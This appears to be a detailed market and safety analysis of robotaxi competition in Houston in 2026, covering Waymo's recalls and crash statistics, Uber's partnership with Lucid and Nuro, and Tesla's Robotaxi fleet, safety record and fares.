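| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
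| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Stopped freeway rides, updated the software from 16 June and resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
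| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

In May, the cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. The June software was supposed to correct both faults and slow the cars when they might be in a construction zone. More incidents followed in the autumn, and the November update failed within three days.

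On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company could show that it had corrected the problem. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing on freeways with people behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

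Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, had already questioned how Waymo checks its quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asked whether the trouble was a drawback of end-to-end machine learning. Waymo has not confirmed that it was. But Nuro also uses an end-to-end model, and engineers can't correct such a model by rewriting one line of code. They usually have to retrain it or add a limit around it, then check that the change hasn't made the car worse at something else.

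The recall changes little in Houston for now, because Waymo wasn't offering freeway rides there. But it suggests that Nuro could take a long time to offer freeway service. Waymo's cars still couldn't reliably tell an open lane from a closed one, even though they had driven far more driverless miles than Nuro's have.

### Police signals and school buses

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, this one for a problem on ordinary streets. One of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and the car was in a collision. Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November, but too little time has passed to judge the update.

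Police direct traffic by hand after games and concerts, and whenever a storm knocks out traffic signals. Nuro's Schwarz gave police gestures as an example of what a trained model handles well, but this collision shows that a safe car must also retain the officer's last instruction while a bus passes between them.

School buses have been a longer-running problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). In November 2026, the agency began examining whether the fix had failed in nearly 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

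Nuro can learn from Waymo's failures because Waymo's public filings describe them in enough detail for Nuro to recreate them in simulation or on its Las Vegas course. If a Gravity drove into standing water or passed a stopped school bus in Houston in 2027, Nuro would have difficulty claiming that the problem was unforeseen.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

Waymo nevertheless reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. In February 2026 it reported that, over 127 million miles without a human driver, crashes causing a serious injury or worse were ten times rarer than for human drivers, and crashes injuring pedestrians were 12 times rarer. By May it was citing 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions over 170 million miles, according to the Miami Herald. Rivers cites a later Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, which would make them 20 times rarer.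 These figures may not all measure the same kind of crash, so they don't prove that the cars are improving.

Waymo divides its crashes by the miles its cars have driven and compares that rate with the rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates. The human figures come largely from police records and traffic estimates. Police never hear about many minor crashes but record most serious injuries, so the comparison is most reliable for serious crashes.

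Waymo calculates these results itself and benefits when they are favorable, but outsiders can check part of the work against NHTSA's published crash reports. A ten-to-one gap is also hard to explain by choices of method alone.

The February result contains almost no evidence about Houston, since Waymo published it on the day its service opened there. Most of the miles came from cities with less rain. The human average also includes people who were drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes, so a careful driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.

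The results are not yet enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 1.5 deaths over the distance in Waymo's February figures, so a fleet could record none or three largely by chance.

Crash rates also leave out many of the failures described above. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision, but regulators still banned the cars from California's freeways because workers were standing in some of the closed zones. An assessment of Nuro should therefore cover dangerous mistakes that didn't end in a crash.

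Nuro won't have comparable evidence by mid-2027. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, Nuro would need to drive 15 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars' rate was no worse, and 150 million to show that it was at least ten times lower. A fleet of 200 Gravitys, each driving 140 miles a day, would take about 18 months to drive 15 million miles and nearly 15 years to drive 150 million.

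Riders in the first months of Uber's Houston service will have to trust Nuro's testing. Waymo's early customers had to trust Waymo's testing too, but unlike them, Uber's riders will be able to choose a safer robotaxi, Waymo's, instead.

### Uber's position as partner and rival

Uber sells Waymo rides in some cities and competes with Waymo in others. Insurance Journal reported in June that customers could get Waymo cars through the Uber app in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix. In Austin and Atlanta, the Uber app is the only way to order one. Waymo runs its own service in Houston, Dallas, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

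Uber already competes with Waymo in Dallas, where it offers cars from Avride, another self-driving developer. Avride has about seven times as many vehicles in Texas as Nuro.

The arrangement helps Uber in two ways. Uber has already seen how passengers use driverless cars, where they have trouble finding them and what they complain about, without waiting for Nuro. It also has other suppliers, so if Nuro were late, Uber could try to bring another company's robotaxis to Houston, though it has announced no plan to do so. A ride in an Avride car there would be good for Uber's customers, but it wouldn't count as the launch with Lucid and Nuro.

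Waymo doesn't need Uber in Houston. It chose to offer rides through its own app there and has since opened the service to everyone. Each city where Waymo succeeds alone makes it less likely to accept a partner in the next one, and puts it in a stronger position to seek better terms from Uber in Austin or Atlanta when those agreements come up for renewal.

### What Uber's riders and human drivers are worth

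Uber can start with very few robotaxis because it already has riders and drivers in Houston. It can send a human driver when no Lucid Gravity is nearby, or when the passenger is going to Bush Intercontinental Airport or to a suburb that the cars don't serve. Waymo has to refuse such trips or make the customer wait, and someone who has been refused twice may stop opening the app.

A mixed fleet is also useful in storms. When Waymo paused in Atlanta in May, customers could still request an Uber with a driver. In Houston, heavy rain would stop the Gravitys and Waymo's cars at about the same time, and of the two companies, only Uber could send human drivers instead. Fares would probably rise, though, because demand increases in a storm and some drivers stay home.

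Human drivers could also keep the robotaxis busier. Suppose an area has 100 ride requests an hour in the evening and 30 an hour at midday, and each car can complete two trips an hour. A company with only robotaxis would need 50 to serve everyone in the evening, and 35 of them would be idle at midday. Uber could run 15 robotaxis, which would be busy at both times, and leave the other 70 trips an hour in the evening to drivers who own their cars. Since an idle Gravity costs nearly as much as a working one, this could determine whether the service makes money.

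Waymo can reduce this disadvantage by charging and cleaning its cars at midday, raising prices in the evening, or keeping a smaller fleet and accepting longer waits. It also supplies its own driving system and app, so it doesn't have to share each fare with a separate ride-hailing company. In Houston, Uber, Nuro and a fleet partner may have to share each Gravity fare.

Waymo also sends a driverless car to everyone who orders a ride in its app, which Uber may not be able to promise. If Uber sends whichever car is closest, a customer who wants a robotaxi could get a human driver several times in a row. This matters to people who prefer to ride alone and to some disabled riders. Waymo quotes Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas, who welcomed a service that reliably accepts guide dogs.

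Waymo's greatest advantage is probably its head start. By mid-2027 its staff will have dealt with a full Houston storm season, and many residents will have taken their first driverless ride with Waymo. It can also add cars quickly, and more than doubled its Texas fleet in about six months. Nationally, it provided 500,000 trips a week in May and aimed for a million by the end of the year.

The two companies' relative positions depend heavily on how much of Houston the robotaxis can serve. Waymo can't handle most of the city's trips with a service area of 50 square miles, so many of its customers will keep the Uber app, and Uber's mixed fleet is a strong advantage. If Waymo added the freeways, the airports and several hundred more square miles before Uber launched its robotaxis, people would need Uber for far fewer trips. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes has probably given Uber more time.

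### Zoox and other possible entrants

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, planned to begin testing in Houston in September 2026. Herger (2026), in *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego*, writes that it would first map the city with sensor-equipped Toyota Highlanders and bring in its purpose-built robotaxis later. Zoox will probably open in Houston after Uber if Uber keeps to its schedule, because mapping comes well before driverless testing and Zoox had only 15 vehicles in all of Texas in early December.

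Zoox is still a serious competitor. It began driverless rides in Santa Monica in late November and expanded its San Francisco service in early December, according to Platform Aeronaut's news list. A company that has opened in several cities may open in the next one faster than its first tests suggest.

Tesla also carries passengers in Houston. MOIA, Volkswagen's robotaxi business, had 12 vehicles in Texas in early December. That figure and Avride's 344 are statewide, and they aren't evidence that either company plans to open in Houston.

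## Competing with Tesla's Robotaxi service in Houston

Tesla has carried passengers in Houston since 18 April 2026, in cars with nobody in the front seats. By late October its service area was about five times as large as Waymo's, but the best outside count found only 34 Tesla cars there, which for now limits how many customers Tesla can take. Tesla's fares are low enough that a Lucid Gravity would struggle to make money if Uber had to match them.

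### From two cars to 34

Tesla runs its Robotaxi service through its own app. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reports that the service opened in about 24 square miles of northwest Harris County, nearly 14 miles from downtown. The area included Jersey Village, Willowbrook and part of the road FM 1960. Anyone there with the app could request a ride, but Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced site that follows Tesla's fleet, showed only two cars operating.

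In May, Shirouzu, Kirkham and Garcia of Reuters wrote that a reporter who tried Tesla's Houston service on a weeknight got one ride. On her second attempt, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and then canceled. She searched for another half hour, found nothing and ordered an Uber.

Tesla expanded its Houston service area for the first time on 26 October, to 254 square miles. The new area, which Tesla drew in the shape of a rocket, stretches from the northwestern suburbs through downtown to Bellaire and the edge of Pasadena. About 1.2 million people live inside it, according to *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The area excludes both of Houston's main airports.

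*Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Robotaxi Tracker counted 34 driverless Model Ys, Tesla's ordinary small SUV, in Houston that day. Spread evenly, that is one car for every 7.5 square miles, compared with one for every 12 at launch. A customer could still be a long way from the nearest car.

The map also overstates where people can ride. Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026, went to Houston to try the larger area. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* that McKanna couldn't get a pickup at a downtown spot well inside the boundary, and that the app quoted him about 40 minutes in the car for a two-block trip. McKanna accepted that other companies' maps also include streets they don't serve, but he considered Tesla's Houston map by far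 the worst he had seen. The five-to-one comparison with Waymo therefore probably overstates Tesla's advantage.

Tesla's hours in Houston are harder to establish. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief from October, gives 6 a.m. to midnight for the service as a whole. Tesla's Model Ys in Dallas began running around the clock on 11 November, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). If Houston still had the October hours in early December, a rider there at 1 a.m. could get a Waymo but not a Tesla.

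### Which rides had a safety monitor

Tesla's Houston rides appear to have operated from the first day without a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who sits in the front of the car and watches the system. Tesla announced the launch with videos of Model Ys driving in Dallas and Houston with the front seats empty, according to Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026). Alvarez (2026) noted in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators* that these were the first cities Tesla opened without a supervised stage.

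Any passenger can see whether somebody is sitting in front, so outsiders can check this without relying on Tesla. Passengers could also see that Austin was different. Tesla opened there in June 2025 with monitors and began removing them in January 2026. In April, only about a dozen of its more than 40 Austin cars were fully driverless. Some weeks later, a Bloomberg reporter had a monitor on three of ten test rides in Austin, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, people operate all of the cars in Tesla's service.

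Tesla has employees in Austin and the Bay Area who can support its robotaxis remotely and drive them if necessary. At the time of the Houston launch, Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026) reported that remote staff supervised the whole Austin fleet. Passengers can't see these staff, so they can't tell from an empty front seat how often someone takes over remotely.

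Nuro still has a safety operator in every Houston Gravity, a stage that Tesla skipped. Tesla instead limited the risk by starting with two cars on suburban roads. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 50,000 miles, two cars would take months to make one, but 34 cars driving 150 miles a day each might make one about every ten days.

### Registered cars and cars in service

Tesla received its Texas authorization on 14 May 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi*. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reported that the registry listed 42 Tesla vehicles when it opened to the public two weeks later. The list then grew quickly, mainly because Tesla began adding the Cybercab, a two-seat car it designed as a robotaxi.

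| Date in 2026 | Tesla vehicles registered in Texas |
| --- | --- |
| 28 May | 42 |
| 9 June | 59 |
| 1 September | 314 (269 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs) |
| 17 November | 1,507 (734 Model Ys and 773 Cybercabs) |
| 26 November | 1,107 Cybercabs, plus the Model Ys |

Tesla had more registered cars than Waymo for the first time on 10 November. Many of them were idle, so Tesla did not necessarily carry more people. A video from mid-November showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked in a Dallas lot, days before the public could ride in one there.

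Riders' logs of the cars they come across offer a partial check. The logs include 518 Cybercabs, 47% of the number registered in late November, according to Hale. The number in service could be higher, since many riders never report a car, or lower on any given day, since a car logged in September may have spent November in a repair shop.

Counts of recently active vehicles can be far smaller than registration counts. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, reported that eight cars had been active in Austin over seven days in September, three weeks after the registry listed 314 in Texas. Platform Aeronaut's *Active Fleet Size by Operator* estimates that 1,244 Tesla robotaxis were active in Texas in early December, hundreds fewer than Tesla had registered by late November.

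The October count of 34 cars is the best figure for Houston alone. It equals less than 5% of the Model Ys that Tesla had registered in Texas three weeks later. Tesla could expand its Houston fleet quickly, because its authorization covers the whole state and Austin is only about three hours' drive away. If it sent 200 of the 589 Cybercabs that riders had not logged to Houston, it would have about seven times as many cars there. Uber can't add robotaxis as fast, because Lucid has to build each new Gravity first.

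### The Cybercab and the Gravity

Tesla sent dozens of gold-colored Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin on 3 September. The car has two doors, two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take control in an emergency (Associated Press, *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026). Dallas became the second city with Cybercabs on 19 November, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

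Observers have photographed Cybercabs being tested in Houston, but the public couldn't ride in one there by early December. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla chose Miami as the third city for public Cybercab rides, with service due to start on 10 December. Houston riders currently get the Model Y, which is an SUV like the Lucid Gravity but much smaller and less expensive.

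If the Cybercab does come to Houston, the most obvious difference will be how many passengers each car can carry. A family of four would have to split up between two Cybercabs but would fit easily in one Gravity. The extra room is worth much less to someone commuting alone. Many ride-hailing customers travel alone or in pairs, so the two-seat Cybercab could take a large share of trips even though it can't carry larger groups.

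The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel matters more when a car is stranded than during an ordinary ride. An employee can get into a stranded Gravity and drive it off a railroad crossing or away from a fire station, but a Cybercab that remote staff can't move has to be towed. Passengers aren't supposed to drive the Gravity either, though some may find the sight of a wheel reassuring.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

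Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Lucid's Gravity also uses lidar and radar. Tesla builds its own cars, software and app, whereas Uber, Lucid and Nuro divide that work.

Price is Tesla's clearest advantage. The Cybercab went on sale in November for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription, according to *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026). The outside estimate for a Gravity with Nuro's sensors is about $100,000. Much of that difference exists because the Cybercab is a small two-seater and the Gravity is a luxury SUV, so it greatly overstates what Tesla saves by leaving out lidar.

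Tesla can move a camera or change the brakes without renegotiating a contract, and it doesn't have to share fares with a technology supplier. It could also open in Houston without a special depot. In April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was using its existing charging stations and service centers, though it would eventually need dedicated sites. But Tesla has no second driving system to fall back on, while Uber could turn to another developer if Nuro disappointed.

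Tesla has expanded faster. By mid-November it was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, while Nuro had not yet opened its first city to the public. Musk has said that Tesla's technology "works anywhere", and he has criticized Waymo for mapping and testing each new city in detail. But he also predicted that Tesla would have at least 500 cars in the Austin area by the end of 2025, and Electrek put the actual number at about 42.

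One of the Dallas rides that Reuters described in May shows what can go wrong without enough local preparation. The car failed four times to make the same left turn at an intersection facing a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. It made the turn after the passenger told a remote attendant. Such confusion would be a serious handicap in Houston, where feeder roads have many junctions between local streets and freeway ramps.

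On safety, the best argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes, and that many serious robotaxi failures come from bad decisions rather than bad sensing. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater and drove in anyway, so another sensor would not have helped. Camera-only cars are also cheaper, so a company can build a larger fleet, which collects more examples of rare events for training. Their software also doesn't have to resolve conflicts between camera and radar readings.

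The case for the extra sensors is that they fail in different ways. Suppose a car's cameras miss one hazard in 1,000 and its lidar misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss only one hazard in 100,000. The misses aren't fully independent, because heavy rain affects both sensors. But the benefit could still be large on an unlit road at night, where a camera-only system has to infer the distance to a person in dark clothes from a very dim image.

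Rain may limit both services. Electrek reported in April that Tesla's service still shut down when it rained and that Houston has more than 100 rainy days a year. Nuro allows the Gravity to drive in light rain. If neither company changes its rain limits before mid-2027, Uber's robotaxis could operate on many days when Tesla's could not.

The extra sensors look like the safer choice for a first year in Houston, when Nuro will know least about its system's weaknesses. Waymo's low crash rate alone doesn't prove that lidar is safer, because Waymo also maps its cities carefully and has tested for much longer than Tesla or Nuro.

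### Crashes, and why the count is not a rate

Tesla reported 17 incidents in Austin between July 2025 and April 2026 to the federal safety agency NHTSA. Two caused minor injuries, and one of those sent someone to the hospital. A human supervisor was on board every time, according to The Next Web. Remote employees crashed the car at low speed in two of the incidents.

Electrek reported that Tesla had the descriptions of what happened in each crash redacted as "confidential business information", while Waymo, Zoox and Nuro published theirs. One January report involved a crash between a stopped robotaxi and an Austin city bus. Without the description, a reader can't tell whether the bus driver was careless or the robotaxi had stopped in an unsafe place.

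The records can also change. Tesla's first report of one of the July 2025 crashes did not mention a hospitalization, but Tesla added it in December, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

Calculating a crash rate from the 17 incidents requires knowing how far the same cars drove in the same period. Tesla said on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven more than 1 million miles without monitors, as James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. That distance cannot be used here, because all 17 incidents happened with a supervisor in the car. Dividing it by 17 would give a meaningless rate of about one incident every 59,000 miles.

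Electrek made a more careful estimate in early 2026, using miles driven with monitors, and got about one crash every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate about nine times as high. But police reports leave out many minor bumps that robotaxi companies must report. Including an estimate of those bumps raises the human rate to about one crash every 200,000 miles, which makes Tesla's rate not quite four times as high. Both comparisons include the Tesla crashes that monitors failed to prevent.

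Austin's police were less critical. Lieutenant William White, who oversees driverless-car safety there, told Reuters in May that Tesla had had no major crashes in the city. He was concerned about speeding, however. On test rides in 2025, the cars consistently drove about 5 miles per hour over the limit. Tesla defended this as keeping up with traffic.

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight Cybercab crashes in about two months. Four happened while the cars were operating without a driver, at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's Turkish-language article *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with injuries happened in faster trials with test drivers, so they are weak evidence about the service that passengers use.

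Tesla presents a much better record. In July it claimed that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Its first robotaxi safety report followed in October. According to DoNews, the fleet had driven 3.1 million miles by 18 October without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla calculated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance.

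If that comparison is fair, the result is very unlikely to be luck, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one in 8,000 chance of having no injury crashes when nine were expected. But it is unclear what Tesla counted. The claim of no injuries can't include the July 2025 crashes, so the report presumably leaves out the first months in Austin. DoNews also lists California among the places covered, which would mean some of the miles had a human driver.

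Houston accounted for about 226,000 of those miles, or 7%. At the human crash rate Tesla used, drivers would average fewer than one injury crash over that distance, so Tesla's cars would have about an even chance of having no injury crashes there even if they were no safer than human drivers. Tesla drove those Houston miles before it extended the service downtown.

On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Reaching that from 3.1 million in mid-October would have taken more than 150,000 miles a day, which is a lot for a fleet that was still quite small in October, so the new total probably includes miles that the safety report left out. Kothari noted that Tesla had not said whether supervised driving counted.

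In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) uses the latest federal data to argue that Tesla's robotaxis are becoming less safe, because crashes have increased faster than miles driven. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, and a few weeks of extra crashes can sharply change the crash rate of a fast-growing fleet. The best test would be a table from Tesla of miles and crashes by city, month and type of supervision. Uber and Nuro could make their service easier to trust by publishing such a table from the start.

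### The Level 4 declaration

Tesla had to sign a statement about what its cars can do before it could run them without drivers in Texas. The Next Web describes this as certifying the cars as Level 4. Tesla has told regulators that most of its cars have only Level 2 driver assistance, which requires the driver to supervise at all times. The robotaxis run a version of the Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to customers. Critics therefore ask how a Model Y robotaxi in Jersey Village can be Level 4 if the Model Y that customers buy is Level 2.

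Tesla did not answer when CNBC asked how it had reached its decision. The closest thing to an answer is a November 2025 email that Bloomberg obtained through a records request. In it, Casey Blaine, a senior Tesla lawyer, told California regulators that the software in Tesla's cars there was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Blaine distinguished those cars from the ones in Texas.

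That answer is coherent, since two identical cars with different software can be at different levels of automation. But Tesla hasn't said publicly how the Texas software differs, and nobody in the state government has to check. By 1 September TxDMV had published no closed complaints about Tesla, but this is weak evidence in Tesla's favor because the department focuses on serious danger.

Remote operators are the harder part of the dispute. Motorhead counts five cases in the federal crash data in which they had intervened, and argues that this casts doubt on whether the system is Level 4. Whether it does depends on what the operators were doing, which the count doesn't show. A system can still be Level 4 if the car stops safely by itself and a person then steers it around a blocked lane, but not if someone has to watch continuously and prevent a crash, wherever that person sits.

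Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Bloomberg in June, when Tesla had 59 registered cars, that the Texas service seemed mostly a publicity or investor-relations exercise. The service has since grown, so that description no longer fits well, but his doubts about reliability may still be justified. Musk said in April that the cars sometimes got stuck, drove in endless loops around construction or were "scared to cross railroads", which would be a nuisance in Houston's East End.

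The label will do little to help customers choose between Tesla and Uber in 2027, because Tesla and Nuro both use it and both certify themselves. The more practical difference is that Nuro has published where and in what weather its cars may drive, and how they respond when conditions get worse.

### What Tesla's fares would do to a premium service

One Houston passenger paid Tesla $8.78 in April for a 4.13-mile, 18-minute trip, according to a receipt in EVANNEX's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi service expands to two new Texas cities*. EVANNEX sells Tesla accessories, but the receipt matches the formula of $3 plus $1.40 a mile that ThePricer reports for Austin in March. The formula also matches the $6.15 Tesla quoted another customer for a 2.25-mile trip in Dallas. Waymo quoted that customer $13.93.

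Fares may have fallen since then. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber* reports that a 19.4-mile Cybercab ride in September cost roughly $27, or about $1.41 a mile. The March formula would have put the same ride at about $30. Neither figure is a current Houston fare, so the calculation below uses the formula that fits the April receipt.

Suppose Uber charged Tesla's price for rides in a Gravity. As in the earlier illustration, assume the car costs $140 a day to keep and $2 per trip to drive, and that each trip involves ten miles of driving. Assume also that six of those miles have a passenger.

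- Tesla would charge $11.40 for such a trip.
- If Uber matched that price and the Gravity's owner kept 70%, the owner would receive $7.98, or about $6 after driving costs. The car would need about 23 paid trips a day to break even, instead of 14.
- A Cybercab that cost $29,990, lasted five years and had the same other expenses would cost about $101 a day. Since Tesla keeps the whole fare, it would break even at about 11 trips.

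To break even at 14 trips, Uber would have to charge about $17 for the same ride, 50% more than Tesla. Uber calls its service with Lucid and Nuro premium, so it presumably doesn't intend to match the lowest fares in the city. Some people will pay extra for a large SUV with a better cabin and room for the whole family. But a commuter who makes the trip twice a day would pay about $11 more each day for the Gravity, and may decide that a Model Y is comfortable enough.

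Tesla's low fares don't prove that its costs are low. In January 2026, Obi (2026), which compares ride-hailing prices, found that Tesla charged less than half as much as Waymo, Uber or Lyft in the Bay Area. Tesla was still paying human drivers in those cars, so it must have set the prices to win customers. Musk has said that the robotaxi business won't be profitable until at least 2027. Tesla can afford to lose money on 34 cars in Houston almost indefinitely, but subsidizing thousands would be much more expensive.

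Availability may be a longer-lasting advantage for Uber than comfort. A Reuters reporter checked Tesla's waiting times in Austin eight times a day for three weeks in April. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time, and in 27% of the checks no car was available. Uber can send a human driver when no Gravity is available. A customer who is late for work will often pay $17 for a car that arrives in five minutes rather than wait half an hour to save $6.

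That protection will weaken if Tesla sends more cars to Houston. Tesla plans to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by the end of summer 2027 to free factory capacity for the Cybercab. If Uber's Houston service opens on time, its first few months could coincide with a large increase in the number of cheap Tesla robotaxis.
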